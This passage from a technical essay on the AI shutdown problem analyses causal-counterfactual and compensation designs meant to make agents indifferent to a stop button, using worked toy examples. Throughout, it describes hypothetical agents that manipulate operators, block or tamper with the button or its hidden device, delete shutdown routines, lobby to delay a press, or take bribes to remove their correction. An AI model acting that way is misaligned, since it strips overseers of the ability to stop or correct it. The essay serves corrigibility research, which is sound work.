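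The proof uses each condition once. When X is certain under every policy, not-X has probability zero, so the second condition gives I_Y0(h) = 0. This figure is an average of I_Y0 over the complete histories that can still follow. None of the values in the average is negative, so all of them must be zero, and the term with R_0 drops out of the reward for good. From h onwards, a policy π is worth

Σ P(h_n | h, π) · I_Y1(h_n) · R_1(h_n)

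where the sum runs over complete histories. Because I_Y1 and R_1 are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, and the sum becomes

I_Y1(h) · V(R_1, π, h)

The first factor is the same for every policy, because Y1 is unriggable. It is also positive, because I_Y1(h) + I_Y0(h) is positive and I_Y0(h) is zero. The second factor is the average of R_1 under π from h onwards. Multiplying every policy's value by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so the agent maximises R_1. The proof for not-X is the same with the two labels swapped.

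How small the weight is doesn't matter, provided that everything else in the agent's reward has the same weight. A press that leaves R_1 with a weight of 0.002 then controls the agent as strongly as one that leaves it with a weight of 1.

In practice an agent may never be certain that the button was pressed. Version 3 adds that a sufficiently high probability of X is enough. The agent has only finitely many policies without random choices, so the best of them beat the rest by some margin, and a small enough change in the weights cannot close it. How small the change must be depends on the rewards. Suppose the agent relies on a display that is wrong one time in a hundred, so that R_1 has 99 times the weight of R_0 after the display shows a press. The agent then shuts down unless continuing to work is worth more than 99 times as much under R_0 as shutting down is under R_1.

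### Why the weights must be independent of the rewards

Theorem 11 fails without independence. Suppose the button has been pressed and R_0 no longer affects the agent's choice. The agent can take action a, which earns 1 under R_1 for certain, or action b, which earns 3 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. On average b earns 0.75, so an agent that maximises R_1 should choose a.

Now suppose the weight on R_1 is 0.9 when b would yield reward and 0.1 otherwise. This could happen if b worked only while a backup generator was running, and the device that presses the button also tended to press it then. The generator runs one time in four whatever the agent does, so Y1 is still unriggable, and the average weight on R_1 is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

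| Action | Average under R_1 | Average with the weight on Y1 | The same if the weight were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.675 | 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 |

The agent chooses b, although a is better under R_1. It pursues the right reward function, R_1, but wrongly plans as if the generator had a three in four chance of running, because the generator is running in three quarters of the cases where the device pressed the button.

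This cannot happen under version 3's definition, since the weight on R_1 is the constant c after a settled press. Version 4 needs a separate condition to rule it out, and that condition is hard to meet for a button in an office. An operator who pressed the button on purpose will probably behave differently afterwards from one who saw it go down by itself. If the operator's behaviour affects how much reward the agent can get under R_1, the weight and the reward are no longer independent.

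### Before the decisive moment

Theorem 11 covers only what the agent does once the event's outcome is settled. Until then, the agent has to prepare for both goals, and it does so in proportion to the probabilities of Y1 and Y0. Armstrong calls this a slight flaw. If the device is equally likely to press the button and to jam it, the agent puts half its effort into preparing for a jammed button, even when it knows that the operator is about to press it.

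Suppose the agent has ten hours to prepare before the operator either presses the button or doesn't. Its score under each goal is the square root of the hours it has spent preparing for that goal. If the operator will press with probability 0.9, an agent that took this probability into account would spend about 9.9 hours preparing to shut down. The agent with the device spends five hours on each goal, however obvious the operator's intention is.

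The designer can adjust how the agent divides its preparation between the two goals by changing the device's two probabilities, or q in the formula with the three-sided die. If Y1 is nine times as likely as Y0, the agent in the example also spends about 9.9 hours preparing to shut down. If q is close to 1, it prepares almost entirely for its ordinary goal, as though nobody would press the button. The agent shuts down after a press whatever the ratio, because Theorem 11 holds for any positive weight. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* adds that such an agent will tend to gather resources beforehand and put off important decisions until it has seen whether the button is pressed, since both help it under either goal.

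### Staff checks at the concert

At the concert, the staff's checks of 1 percent of attendees can play the part of the hidden device, because the robot cannot influence whom they check. X is again a wristband on the attendee, and a drink earns 1 under R_1 and −1 under R_0. Let Y1 be the event that the staff check the attendee and the attendee is an adult, and Y0 the event that they check and the attendee is a minor. After a check, adults have wristbands and minors do not, so each event occurs only with its own outcome. (The appendix to version 4 sets the example up for the event of *not* having a wristband, which reverses the two labels.)

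To prove that these events are unriggable, Armstrong uses an equivalent model in which the starting state also determines whether the staff will check this attendee, so Y1 and Y0 depend only on the starting state. The second condition also holds exactly. If the robot withheld every wristband, the adults whom the staff checked would still get one. They make up 1 in 200 attendees, which matches the 1/200 probability of Y1.

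At the bar, the robot then has the following weights:

| Situation at the bar | Weight on R_1 | Weight on R_0 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks adult, has a wristband from the robot | 2/299 | 0 | Serve |
| Looks under age, has a wristband from the robot | 1/298 | 0 | Serve |
| Looks adult, the robot withheld the wristband | 0 | 1/298 | Don't serve |
| Looks under age, the robot withheld the wristband | 0 | 2/299 | Don't serve |
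| The staff added a wristband | 1 | 0 | Serve |
| The staff removed the wristband | 0 | 1 | Don't serve |

In the first row, someone who looks adult and has kept the robot's wristband is an adult with probability 200/299. The staff have checked one such adult in a hundred, which gives a weight of 2/299. The weight on R_0 is zero because a minor whom the staff had checked would have lost the wristband. (For the two rows with 1/298, the appendix has 1/299, an error that does not affect the result.) The weights add up to less than 0.007 in some rows and to 1 in others, so this example meets version 4's conditions but not version 3's.

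The second row shows that the real wristband determines what the robot does. The robot estimates a probability of about 66 percent that this attendee is a minor, but it still serves the drink. The robot with the policy counterfactual would refuse, because it goes by the attendee's probable age.

At the entrance, the bar reward no longer favours either choice. Consider someone who looks under age. The probability that this person is an adult whom the staff will check is 1/3 × 1/100, or 1/300. If the robot gives a wristband, that adult keeps it and gets a drink. If the robot withholds it, the staff add one, and that adult also gets a drink. The bar reward is 1/300 on average either way. For someone who looks adult, it is 2/300 either way. Only the fines for wrong wristbands then distinguish giving from withholding:

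| Action at the entrance | Attendee looks under age | Attendee looks adult |
|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | −0.003 | 0.003 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for ID | −0.997 | −0.993 |

*Average reward over both stages. Own arithmetic from the model's probabilities.*

The robot gives wristbands to people who look adult and withholds them from the rest, as Armstrong's Proposition 12 states. His proof assumes that the choice at the entrance doesn't affect the chance of a drink. This assumption fails for a robot that serves according to wristbands, since giving someone a wristband makes a drink more likely. The conclusion still holds because the extra drinks all go to people whom the staff have not checked, and those drinks earn nothing.

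The original robot stood to gain almost a whole point by giving a wristband to someone who looked under age, whereas this one loses 0.003. The loss is small, but nothing at the bar gives it an incentive to hand one over, so a tenfold fine would make the loss ten times larger. The robot also has little reason to find out anyone's age. It would ask for ID only if asking reduced its reward by less than 1/300, while the robot with the policy counterfactual would ask for any reduction below 1/3.

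This design closely resembles effective disbelief, in which the robot acted as if the staff checked everyone. Armstrong shows that the two rewards differ in only one term. Asking for ID lowers the reward by 0.01 on average under effective disbelief, because the penalty counts only if there is a check, and by the full 1 under the causal counterfactual. The robot's best policy is the same in both cases.

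The small weights become a problem when another part of the reward counts in full. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.01 for each drink to cover the cost of pouring it. Serving an unchecked customer with a wristband is worth at most 2/299, or about 0.007, so the robot would serve only the few people who got their wristbands from the staff. Multiplying the bar reward by 100 would make the robot serve the others again, but it would not restore its behaviour at the entrance. The robot would save nearly 0.01 in pouring costs by withholding a wristband from someone who looks adult, and lose only 0.003 through the higher risk of a fine, so it would withhold wristbands from everyone. The designer has to put the cost of pouring inside R_1 and R_0, where it counts only if the staff have checked.

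## What can break control through such an event?

Theorem 11 requires the agent to be certain whether X has happened. Version 3 of Armstrong's paper relaxes this to near-certainty, but gives no figure for how near.

### How sure the agent has to be

In version 3 the two weights always add up to a constant c, which is enough to work out a sufficient bound. (The bound is an own derivation and does not appear in Armstrong's paper.)

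Take a history h at which the agent is almost sure of a press. Let G be the gap in expected R_1 between the best policy from h onwards and the next best, among policies without random choices. Let D be the spread of R_0 − R_1, meaning its highest value over the complete histories that can still follow, minus its lowest. Since I_Y1 equals c − I_Y0, the reward becomes

R = c · R_1 + I_Y0 · (R_0 − R_1)

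On the first term, a policy that is not the best under R_1 loses at least cG on average. The second term can make up only part of this loss. Y0 is unriggable, so I_Y0 averages I_Y0(h) whatever the agent does, and two policies can differ on this term by at most I_Y0(h) times D. The agent therefore does what is best under R_1 whenever

I_Y0(h) · D < c · G

With c = 0.001, G = 1 and D = 100, I_Y0(h) must be below 0.00001 for the agent to obey. Y0 is never more probable than not-X (nobody pressed the button), so a probability of not-X below 1 in 100,000 is always enough. The agent can often be much less sure that the button was pressed and still obey. If the complete record will show whether it was pressed, the constant sum makes I_Y0(h) exactly c times the probability of not-X, so the agent obeys as long as that probability is below 1 percent.

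No weaker bound would work in general. Suppose shutting down earns 1 under R_1 and 0 under R_0. Carrying on earns 0 under R_1 and 99 under R_0, so D is 100 and G is 1. Shutting down is then worth 0.001 − I_Y0 and carrying on is worth 99 · I_Y0, and the two are equal when I_Y0 is exactly 0.00001.

G may be very small when many policies are almost equally good, but the harm is then small too. By the same reasoning, the agent never gives up more than D · I_Y0(h) / c of its expected R_1. If I_Y0 is a tenth of the threshold in the example, the agent gives up at most 0.1.

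The size of D is more worrying. If R_0 is an open-ended goal, D grows with the agent's abilities, and the certainty the agent needs before obeying a press grows in proportion. A designer can limit D by capping both reward functions, but the agent will then stop trying once it reaches the cap. Version 4 has no constant sum, but if the weights are independent of the rewards from h onwards, the corresponding condition is I_Y0(h) · D_0 < I_Y1(h) · G, where D_0 is the spread of R_0 alone.

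### Just before the press

Until X is settled, the agent acts on the device's odds, not the operator's intentions. This does the most damage when the agent takes an irreversible step. For example, suppose a robot runs a pottery kiln, and starting a firing has a reward of 4 under R_0 and -3 under R_1. The robot sees the operator running towards the stop button and is 99 percent sure that she will press it.

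On that estimate, starting the firing is worth 0.99 × (−3) + 0.01 × 4, or −2.93. But the robot earns reward only in the branches where the device acts, and her own action makes no difference in those branches. If the device is equally likely to press the button and to jam it, the firing is worth 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 4, or 0.5, so the robot lights the kiln while she is still crossing the yard.

If Y1 is nine times as likely as Y0, the firing is worth −2.3 and the robot waits. It then also waits on days when nobody is near the button, because the ratio is fixed regardless of the evidence. The designer could let the device's odds depend on something recorded before the robot started, such as the operator's assessment of the risks. That would help with doubts she already had, but not with any that arise from watching the robot work.

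The same disregard for the operator's intentions makes the agent easy for trading partners to exploit. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* points out that the agent will accept bets that make sense only if the button press is unrelated to what the operator wants. Suppose she is sure to push the button, the device jams it one time in a thousand, and money is worth the same to the agent under both goals. Insurance that pays 10 if the button stays up when she pushes it is worth 0.01, but the agent would pay almost 5 for it.

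Commenters under *A shutdown problem proposal* raise this objection against a related design. Its agent consists of two subagents that can veto each other's plans, one acting as if the button will certainly go down and the other as if it certainly will not. One commenter replies that people should expect a correctable agent to be somewhat inefficient, so bad bets need not rule out the design. The same commenter suggests adding a third subagent that uses an undistorted model of the world to bet against the other two on an internal market. Whether this would bring back a motive to influence the button remains open. Another commenter thinks that an agent shouldn't have to make bad bets to be obedient. Losing money seems the milder problem, since the designer can restrict what the agent trades but would find it much harder to list every irreversible step the agent might take in the minute before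 a press.

### People whose press was blocked

A button may stay up because nobody wanted to press it or because somebody pressed it and it jammed. People behave very differently in these two cases. In *All the indifference designs*, Armstrong credits two other AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jessica Taylor, with seeing that his early design used the wrong case. It compared a press that works with a press that fails, but the designer wants to compare a press that works with no press at all.

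Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* points out that if the button fails, people will try to stop the agent by other means, with bombs if necessary. This lowers the reward the agent can get under R_0, so it prefers a policy that keeps people from trying, for instance by manipulating them psychologically.

An example with invented figures shows how strong this motive can be. Shutting down earns the agent 10 under R_1, and undisturbed work earns it 12 under R_0. There is an even chance that the operator will want to press the button. If the button jams when she presses it, she cuts the power and the work earns only 2. Beforehand, the agent can win her trust so thoroughly that she would leave the power on, but doing so lowers its reward by 1 under both R_0 and R_1.

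| | Leaves her alone | Wins her over |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the device presses the button | 10 | 9 |
| Average reward if the device jams it | 7 | 11 |
| Expected reward, at 0.001 for each | 0.017 | 0.020 |

The agent wins the operator over, even though the button actually jams when she presses it in only one of 2,000 cases. The agent loses 1 by making this effort and avoids an average loss of only 0.005, so it would not bother if it weighted every branch by its true probability. It manipulates her in all 2,000 cases, and an operator who trusts the agent that much is less likely to press the button in the first place.

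Strictly speaking, this is not a counterexample to Theorem 11, because the theorem doesn't cover operators who would react to a jammed button. Among cases where the button stays up, R_0 tends to be lower when the device jammed it, so I_Y0 and R_0 are not independent and version 4's conditions fail.

Telling people not to use force when the button fails would remove the motive, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic. Taylor traces both the bets and the manipulation to an agent that ignores most of the actual probability. Taylor would prefer a method without causal counterfactuals but is unsure whether one exists. Arbital describes a similar suspicion about an agent that cuts the link between the button and its causes, because such an agent may give the actual world a probability at or near zero.

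*Stop button*, a proposal on an online forum, applies the counterfactual to people's wish to press the button instead of to the button itself. One part of the reward covers an imagined world in which people want to press the button, and it rewards the agent if they succeed and the agent stops. The other part covers a world in which they don't want to press it, and it rewards the agent for pursuing its ordinary goal. Nobody is blocked from pressing the button in either world, so the agent has no frustrated operator to placate.

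A critic commenting on *Stop button* imagines that the agent starts doing something lethal and people rush to stop it. The agent locks the doors, because only an imposed wish to stop it affects its reward, and these people have an ordinary reason for theirs. The proposal's author answers that imposing a wish people already have changes nothing, so a policy of locking the doors scores badly in the world where people are made to want to press the button. The critic replies that a capable agent would notice that nothing was imposing wishes on anyone and conclude that its reward was not defined for this situation.

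The critic has a point because of the fourth condition, which requires that one of the two events always remain possible. A designer can install a device that actually jams a button once in a thousand times, so the agent cannot rule out that the button has just jammed, but nobody can install a device that changes an operator's mind at random. An agent that knows this can rule out both events, unless its designer makes it plan with a model that it has reason to think is false.

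The concert example avoids the problem in a more practical way. Chance decides whether the staff check an attendee but never overrules what they find, so no one has reason to resist. But the staff are checking a person's age, which the robot cannot change. If they were judging the robot's own conduct, the verdict would depend on its policy, and the two auxiliary events would be riggable.

### Moving the event without changing its odds

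The chess agent described by Armstrong and colleagues swaps its reward functions and then loses on purpose, without changing the probability of each goal. The causal counterfactual does not rule out this behaviour. Let X be the event that the agent ends up with white's reward function, and let Y1 be X and Y0 be not-X. Both are unriggable, neither is more probable than it should be, and their probabilities always add up to 1. The example therefore meets all of version 3's conditions, but the agent still gains by swapping.

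Version 4 also requires each weight to be independent of its reward, but the definition doesn't specify from which point or under which policies this must hold. If it must hold from the start and under every policy, it rules out control itself. For example, an agent might shut down exactly when the button goes down, with even odds of a press. When the button is down, the weight on R_1 is 0.002 and the agent earns 10 under R_1. When it is up, both are zero. Because the agent obeys the button, the weight and the reward are correlated. The average of their product is 0.01, while independence would make it equal the product of their averages, 0.005.

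Requiring independence only once X is settled makes more sense, and it is enough for the proof of Theorem 11. The chess agent meets this requirement because the weight is fixed at 1 or 0 once the coin has landed. On this reading, Version 4 stops the agent from exploiting such links after X is settled, but not before.

If control depends on a button, the agent might be able to plug the hidden device that presses it into either of two random sources. Each source triggers a press one time in a thousand, but the second does so only while a backup generator is running, which is a quarter of the time. If R_1 yields 3 when the generator is running and 0 otherwise, its average over the device's presses is 0.75 with the first source and 3 with the second. The agent therefore switches to the second source, which does not change the probability of Y1. If the generator's state becomes visible by the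 time of the press, the weight and the reward are independent from then on.

The remedy is to make Y1 and Y0 uninfluenceable, for instance by having the device follow a number that somebody drew and sealed before the agent started. The agent then cannot change what the event depends on, but it can still arrange for other things to depend on the event, for example by agreeing to give up its fuel on nights when the device does not act in return for double rations on nights when it does.

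### The device as a target

Such a contract would also reveal whether the device had acted. If no extra fuel arrives, the agent learns that neither Y1 nor Y0 has happened, so both weights drop to zero and every action earns the same reward. The agent's reward then no longer gives it any reason to respond when the operator presses the button. A relay that clicks when the device acts would have the same effect whenever it stayed silent, which would be 998 times in 1,000.

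Control can also fail in the opposite way, if the agent can operate the device. In the earlier example of the operator and the door, the agent expected a total reward of 0.022, because it earned reward in only one in 500 cases. If it could make the device jam the button every time, it would always bring about Y0 and earn 12, more than 500 times as much. Under the plain compound reward, locking the door raised its reward only from 11 to 12. If the designer is wrong about the device's security, the agent therefore has far more to gain from tampering with the device than it had from tampering with the button.

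Much therefore depends on whether Y1 means that the device moves or that the sealed number calls for a press. Under the second definition, the agent gains nothing by forcing the device, because doing so doesn't change the number. The agent does worse if it disconnects the device from the button, because the button then gives it no information about the number. It must choose one goal blindly and can expect at most 0.012. The designer has to keep the number secret.

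### A button that nobody can reach

A press travels from the operator's hand to the button, and then as a signal from the button to the agent. The agent has a reason to maintain the second link, because it learns through that link what the device has done, but it has no reason to maintain the first. Locking the door did not change its expected reward, so if stacking crates in front of the button would raise its reward by even 0.001 under either goal, it will stack them there. It would also leave a broken push-plate unrepaired if the device could still work the contact behind it.

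A similar dispute about the signal arose in the comments on *A shutdown problem proposal*. One commenter feared that the agent would build copies of itself without the part that transmits the signal. The reply was that each subagent acts as if the button will be in the position it favours, so an unreliable reading can only hurt it. This addresses tampering with the signal, but not the possibility that the agent keeps the operator from reaching the button.

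Soares and colleagues wanted agents that tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons. Recent work often sets this aside. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists repair among the original requirements but places it outside its scope. *Corrigibility Transformation* lists five requirements from the same source but omits repair. A designer who uses the causal counterfactual can make both R_1 and R_0 also reward a clear path and a working button, but this will cover only the kinds of damage the designer has thought of.

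The construction also does not limit what the two goals reward, as Holtman's example of the smiling teacher showed for learning processes. If R_0 rewards good reviews from the operator, the agent has reason to flatter her, and she may then not press the button when she should.

### What counts as a press

Designers have to build the reward in the agent's own model, so the guarantees hold only in that model, and the model's definition of "pressed" determines whether the button counts as pressed. Suppose X is the event that a stop message arrives on a certain channel, and the cable has come loose. The operator pushes the button, but no message arrives. In the model, X has definitely not happened, so the agent maximises R_0, as Theorem 11 guarantees, even though the operator pushed the button.

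The time of the press matters as much. Taylor's version, like the button example, allows a press at only one moment. If that moment is noon and the operator becomes alarmed at one o'clock, she can no longer use the button. Because it was not pressed at noon, the agent is now an ordinary maximiser of R_0, with the usual reasons to keep her away from the power supply.

Taylor notes that the design can be adapted to several possible moments. One way is to let X be a press at any time in a ten-hour day. The device presses the button at a random hour with a total probability of 0.001, or jams it all day with the same probability. After nine hours without a press, only a tenth of the chance of Y1 is left, so the agent prepares ten times as much for R_0 as for R_1. It will still obey a press in the last hour, but it is least prepared for one then.

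A physical device has one clear advantage over instructions to plan as if something false were true, because an agent that believes in a hidden device is right. A commenter under *A shutdown problem proposal* says it remains difficult to build an agent that does not override the false beliefs its makers hard-coded into it. If an agent with a real device mistakenly came to think that the device probably no longer worked, both weights would shrink together and it would still obey, as long as no other part of its reward counted in full.

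Rival designs are also vulnerable to error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as in direct learning, an agent treats a person's orders as evidence about that person's goal. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, found that such an agent can still resist correction if it starts with wrong assumptions about the person's values or rationality. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this result as the fragile side of the approach. An agent with the causal counterfactual does not need to model why the operator pressed the button once the press is settled. It needs an accurate model of the device, which is much simpler to model than a person. Until the press, however, it also acts on predictions of what people do when a button does not work.

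## Can the agent be compensated so that it does not care about the event?

Both counterfactual methods replace the button in the reward with something the agent cannot rig. A third approach keeps the riggable button and compensates the agent with extra reward for whatever it loses when a press changes its goal. If the compensation is exact, the agent loses nothing from a press, so it has no reason to prevent one.

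### Paying for the lost goal

The idea goes back to the guard with the detonator in Armstrong's 2010 report. The designers can read and edit the AI's utility function, u, which gives a score to each possible world, but it is too complicated for them to follow. A quantum measurement, X, almost certainly sets off the explosives if its result is 1. Armstrong groups together the worlds that share the same history up to the measurement. In each group, U(E_1) is the average utility of the worlds in which the result is 1, and U(E_0) is the average of those in which it is 0. The AI's new utility function, v, is the same as u if the result is 0. If the result is 1, it is

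v = u − U(E_1) + U(E_0)

Both results now have the same average utility in every group. Armstrong proves that, before the measurement, the AI makes the same decisions whatever the probability of a detonation. The AI can still defect, but if it does, it will most likely leave the explosives alone, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

The same compensation works when the event changes the agent's goal. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 if it keeps its old goal, R_0, and 4 if the operator presses a button that gives it a new goal, R_1. The chance of a press is one half, and the agent can block the button, which lowers its reward by 1 under either goal. Without compensation, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 and blocking it is worth 9. If a press also brings compensation of 6, leaving the button alone is worth 10, and the agent has no reason to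 block it. If the new goal were worth 15, the compensation would be −5, and the agent would have no reason to seek a press either. Once the agent has received the compensation, nothing it does can change the amount, so it pursues R_1 as if there had been no compensation.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, credits Armstrong with recognizing that the agent can calculate the compensation itself when someone presses the button, so the designer does not have to balance the two goals in advance.

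### What the payment cancels

Soares and colleagues used compensation to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. In the notation of the compound reward, p is the probability of a press, V_1 is the average of R_1 if a press occurs, and V_0 is the average of R_0 if none occurs. A press also brings a payment of V_0 − V_1, so a policy is worth

V = p · (V_1 + V_0 − V_1) + (1 − p) · V_0 = V_0

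The probability p has dropped out, as intended, but so has V_1. Before a press, the agent therefore gives no weight to how well it will do under its new goal.

Arbital credits Yudkowsky and the researcher Benja Fallenstein with the argument that this makes the switch fragile. Suppose the agent deletes its shutdown routine, so that its behaviour after a press would score −100 under R_1 instead of 4. The compensation then rises from 6 to 110, so a press is still worth 10. If deleting the routine frees memory worth 0.01 under R_0, the agent deletes it. Fixing the compensation at the agent's current estimate doesn't help, because the agent would then disapprove of later versions of itself that use a different estimate. According to Holtman, Soares and colleagues prove that their designs don't meet the requirement that an agent pass on its shutdown behaviour to the agents it builds. They conclude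 that the problem remains "wide-open".

The other fault is that V_0 averages over only the cases in which nobody presses the button. An agent can raise this average by arranging for presses to coincide with bad luck. Suppose its ordinary work is worth 10, and it can buy a lottery ticket that costs 1 and has a one in 1,000 chance of winning 100. The ticket is a bad buy, but the agent can arrange to press its own button whenever the ticket loses. If there is no press, the ticket must have won, so V_0 is 10 − 1 + 100 = 109. The payment brings every losing case up to 109. The agent therefore buys the ticket and shuts itself down in 999 cases out of 1,000.

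Armstrong calls a comparison of this kind an evidential counterfactual, because the agent treats a press, or its absence, as evidence about the rest of the world. The agent gains nothing just from making a press more or less likely, but it does gain from arranging things so that a press, or its absence, is evidence of a better outcome. Designs that assign a press a fixed probability have the same fault, as in the earlier example of quiet and busy days.

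Arbital shows that requiring the assumed probability of a press to match the real one can leave the agent without any consistent choice. Suppose an asteroid will hit the Earth with 99 percent probability, and the agent assumes a 10 percent chance of a press. Its best plan is to press the button if the asteroid hits, as though this cut the chance of a hit to 10 percent. But the real chance of a press is then 99 percent. If the agent assumes 99 percent, its best plan is to press the button if the asteroid misses, which makes the real chance 1 percent. If it assumes 1 percent, it returns to its first plan. Chris Olah, an AI researcher, and Jessica Taylor therefore proposed the version with an outside intervention on the button, which led to the causal counterfactual.

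The agent can also estimate its loss from the moment of the press, instead of from cases without a press. When the lottery ticket has lost, the old goal is worth only 9 from that point on. The agent then receives enough compensation to bring it up to 9, so it gains nothing from the trick with the ticket.

But this estimate has the same problem as the causal counterfactual, because it assumes that the agent carries on with its old goal after a press, which would frustrate the operator. If she would then cut the power, the old goal would be worth only 2 instead of 10. The payment would therefore bring the agent up to only 2, and the agent would again do better by preventing the press.

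### A share in the new goal

Version 4 of Armstrong's paper uses the second kind of estimate for what he calls a seamless transition. The agent should pursue R_0 up to a set time t, planning as if it would always do so, and then switch to R_1. Just after t, it gets a corrective reward that depends on its history h:

C(h) = V*(R_0, h) − V(R_1, π_A, h)

V*(R_0, h) is the value of the best policy under R_0 from that point on, and π_A is the agent's own policy. The first term compensates the agent for the reward it gives up. The second subtracts any gain it could have made by preparing for R_1 in advance. With the first term alone, the agent in the earlier example would get 10 + 4 after a press and 10 otherwise, so it would have an incentive to get the button pressed.

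According to Armstrong's Theorem 17, the agent's policy is optimal for R_0 up to time t and for R_1 afterwards. Before the change, the expected total is V(R_1) + V*(R_0) − V(R_1), which equals V*(R_0). After the change, the compensation C is a fixed sum, so only R_1 affects the agent's choices.

In the concert example, the robot's reward changes from R_0, which covers the fines at the entrance, to R_1, which covers the drinks at the bar. The corrective reward cancels everything the robot gains at the bar by giving out extra wristbands, so the robot gives wristbands only to people who look adult, and later serves whoever is wearing one.

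The transition is exact but unstable. Armstrong calls the corrected sum a "pseudo-reward", because an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose by it. His remedy is to subtract slightly less:

C(h) = V*(R_0, h) − (1 − ε) · V(R_1, π_A, h)

Before the change, the agent then expects V*(R_0) + ε · V(R_1), where ε is a small positive number. He suggests that this makes the correction more stable and that the agent will probably still behave as Theorem 17 describes.

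How small ε has to be depends on the rewards. For an attendee who looks under age, giving a wristband raises the expected fine by 1/300 and the expected reward at the bar by 0.99. If ε is above 1/297, or about 0.0034, the robot again gives wristbands to everyone. If ε is 0.001, the robot behaves well, but the change of goal is then worth only 0.0005 per attendee to it, because half the attendees have wristbands and each of those brings a reward of 1 at the bar. The robot would dismantle the change if doing so gained it more reward than that.

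The extra term can also work against the designer. If the agent expects a negative score under R_1, a positive ε gives it a reason to remove the switch, so the designer must set the scale of R_1 so that its expected value stays above zero. If a button triggers the change, the term that makes the agent protect the switch also makes it slightly prefer that the button be pressed. With ε at 0.01, the agent that expected 10 and 4 gets 10.04 after a press and 10 without one.

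In his 2010 report, Armstrong expected a self-improving AI to keep its compensated utility function unless it had a special reason not to, such as another agent's threat to blow up every AI that has one. But he warned that this was not certain. The AI might also undermine the scheme in other ways, such as by raising the value of defecting in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

### A car factory with a stop button

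Holtman claims to have fixed the fault that Soares and colleagues found. He attributes part of the fault to their model, in which the agent's reward function lies outside the world and nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman instead makes the reward function part of the world, so the agent can change or lose it. The agent uses its current reward function to judge any successor, which gives it a reason to avoid successors that would act differently.

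He tests this in a simulated car factory. In each of 25 steps, the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and spend the rest of its capacity on lobbying. An electric car always earns a reward of 1. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 after that. Without lobbying, they press it at the end of step 6. The agent can lobby for them to press it earlier or later.

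Without compensation, the agent lobbied for a later press as soon as it had any influence over the date. When each round of lobbying could delay the press by one and a half steps or more, people never pressed the button. Raising the post-press reward for an electric car to exactly 2 stopped the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

At the moment of the press, Holtman's correction automatically gives the agent the value of carrying on under the old reward function minus the value of acting on the new one. In the factory, this makes up for the 10 points per step that the agent loses by building electric cars. The corrected agent did not lobby at any level of lobbying power Holtman tested. It built petrol cars until the press and electric cars afterwards.

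The agent also protected its reward function. Holtman gave it a chance to change the reward for electric cars before the press. It was indifferent to new values below 2, which left petrol cars the better choice, but refused values of 2 or more, which would have made electric cars at least as good. It also refused to make petrol cars worth 1 or more after the press.

The formula helps to explain why the agent protects a goal that the payment seemed to cancel. Holtman's payment is calculated as if an agent with the proper new reward function takes over after the press. If the agent has tampered with that function, its successor scores less, and the payment doesn't make up for the loss. But the payment does make up for damage that would lower even a faithful successor's score. Suppose the agent could scrap the machinery for electric cars before the press and use the metal to build one more petrol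 car. The new goal would be worth less, but the payment would rise by the same amount, so the agent would scrap the machinery. Holtman's construction therefore protects the agent's instructions for what to do after a press, but this payment gives the agent no reason to preserve the equipment it would need to follow them.

The agent can also be bribed to give up this protection. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars if it deleted its correction function. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then went back to lobbying. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars. He warns that if the penalty is too high, the agent might devote a lot of resources to guarding its reward function against meteorites, and anyone could extort cars from it by threatening to alter the function,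 even if the threat was not very credible.

Holtman claims that, with further corrections, his design meets all five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button, and a sixth of his own. His proofs cover a large class of simulated worlds but exclude hostile ones, where some outside force is strong enough to break the safeguards. He also reports that an agent in his later work meets all these requirements but is still less open to correction than people would want.

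### Routes around the button

An agent that is indifferent to whether its button is pressed may still have a reason to tamper with it. Holtman let his corrected agent press the button itself or permanently disable it, and varied how many cars the agent could build in the step when it did so. If either action reduced output by 1 percent, the agent left the button alone. If output stayed the same, it was indifferent. If output rose by 1 percent, it pressed or disabled the button at the first opportunity. Holtman thinks designers can usually prevent this by making the button take substantial resources to tamper with.

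Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, is less confident that compensation works. He considers an AI system that infers a person's values from their orders, but has a 10 percent chance of starting with a sign error in its reward function. The designers program it to shut down on command, but this works only in one situation. They also give it as much reward for shutting down there as it would have expected from carrying on. But the system can reach its goal by a route that avoids this situation.

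If the detour leaves the system slightly worse off, it passes the button, and the operator can shut down a faulty system. She can then expect an outcome worth 0.9 if she gives suitable orders. If the detour leaves the system slightly better off, the faulty system takes it. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5 percent of cases, and no orders make the operator's expected outcome positive. Carey considers the second case just as realistic, since a system might find another use for the button's parts or computing power. His objection becomes more serious as agents become more capable, because Holtman's remedy requires the designer to ensure that every way around the button leaves the agent worse off.

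A designer could instead keep the system exactly indifferent between shutting down and avoiding shutdown, but then nothing determines which it will do. Carey considers letting the person's order break the tie. The system would be indifferent whenever it could affect the chance of a shutdown, so it would defer to the person in all those situations. There would then be little point in giving it any autonomy.

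### Learning from interruptions

Compensation is simpler when people interrupt an agent without changing its goal. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot gets no reward. A trip outside therefore brings 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay indoors, although the designer considers the work outside more important.

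Whether it learns this depends on how it updates its estimates. After an action that earns r and leads to a new situation s′, Q-learning, the method that the child in the grid used, moves its estimate Q for that action towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a)

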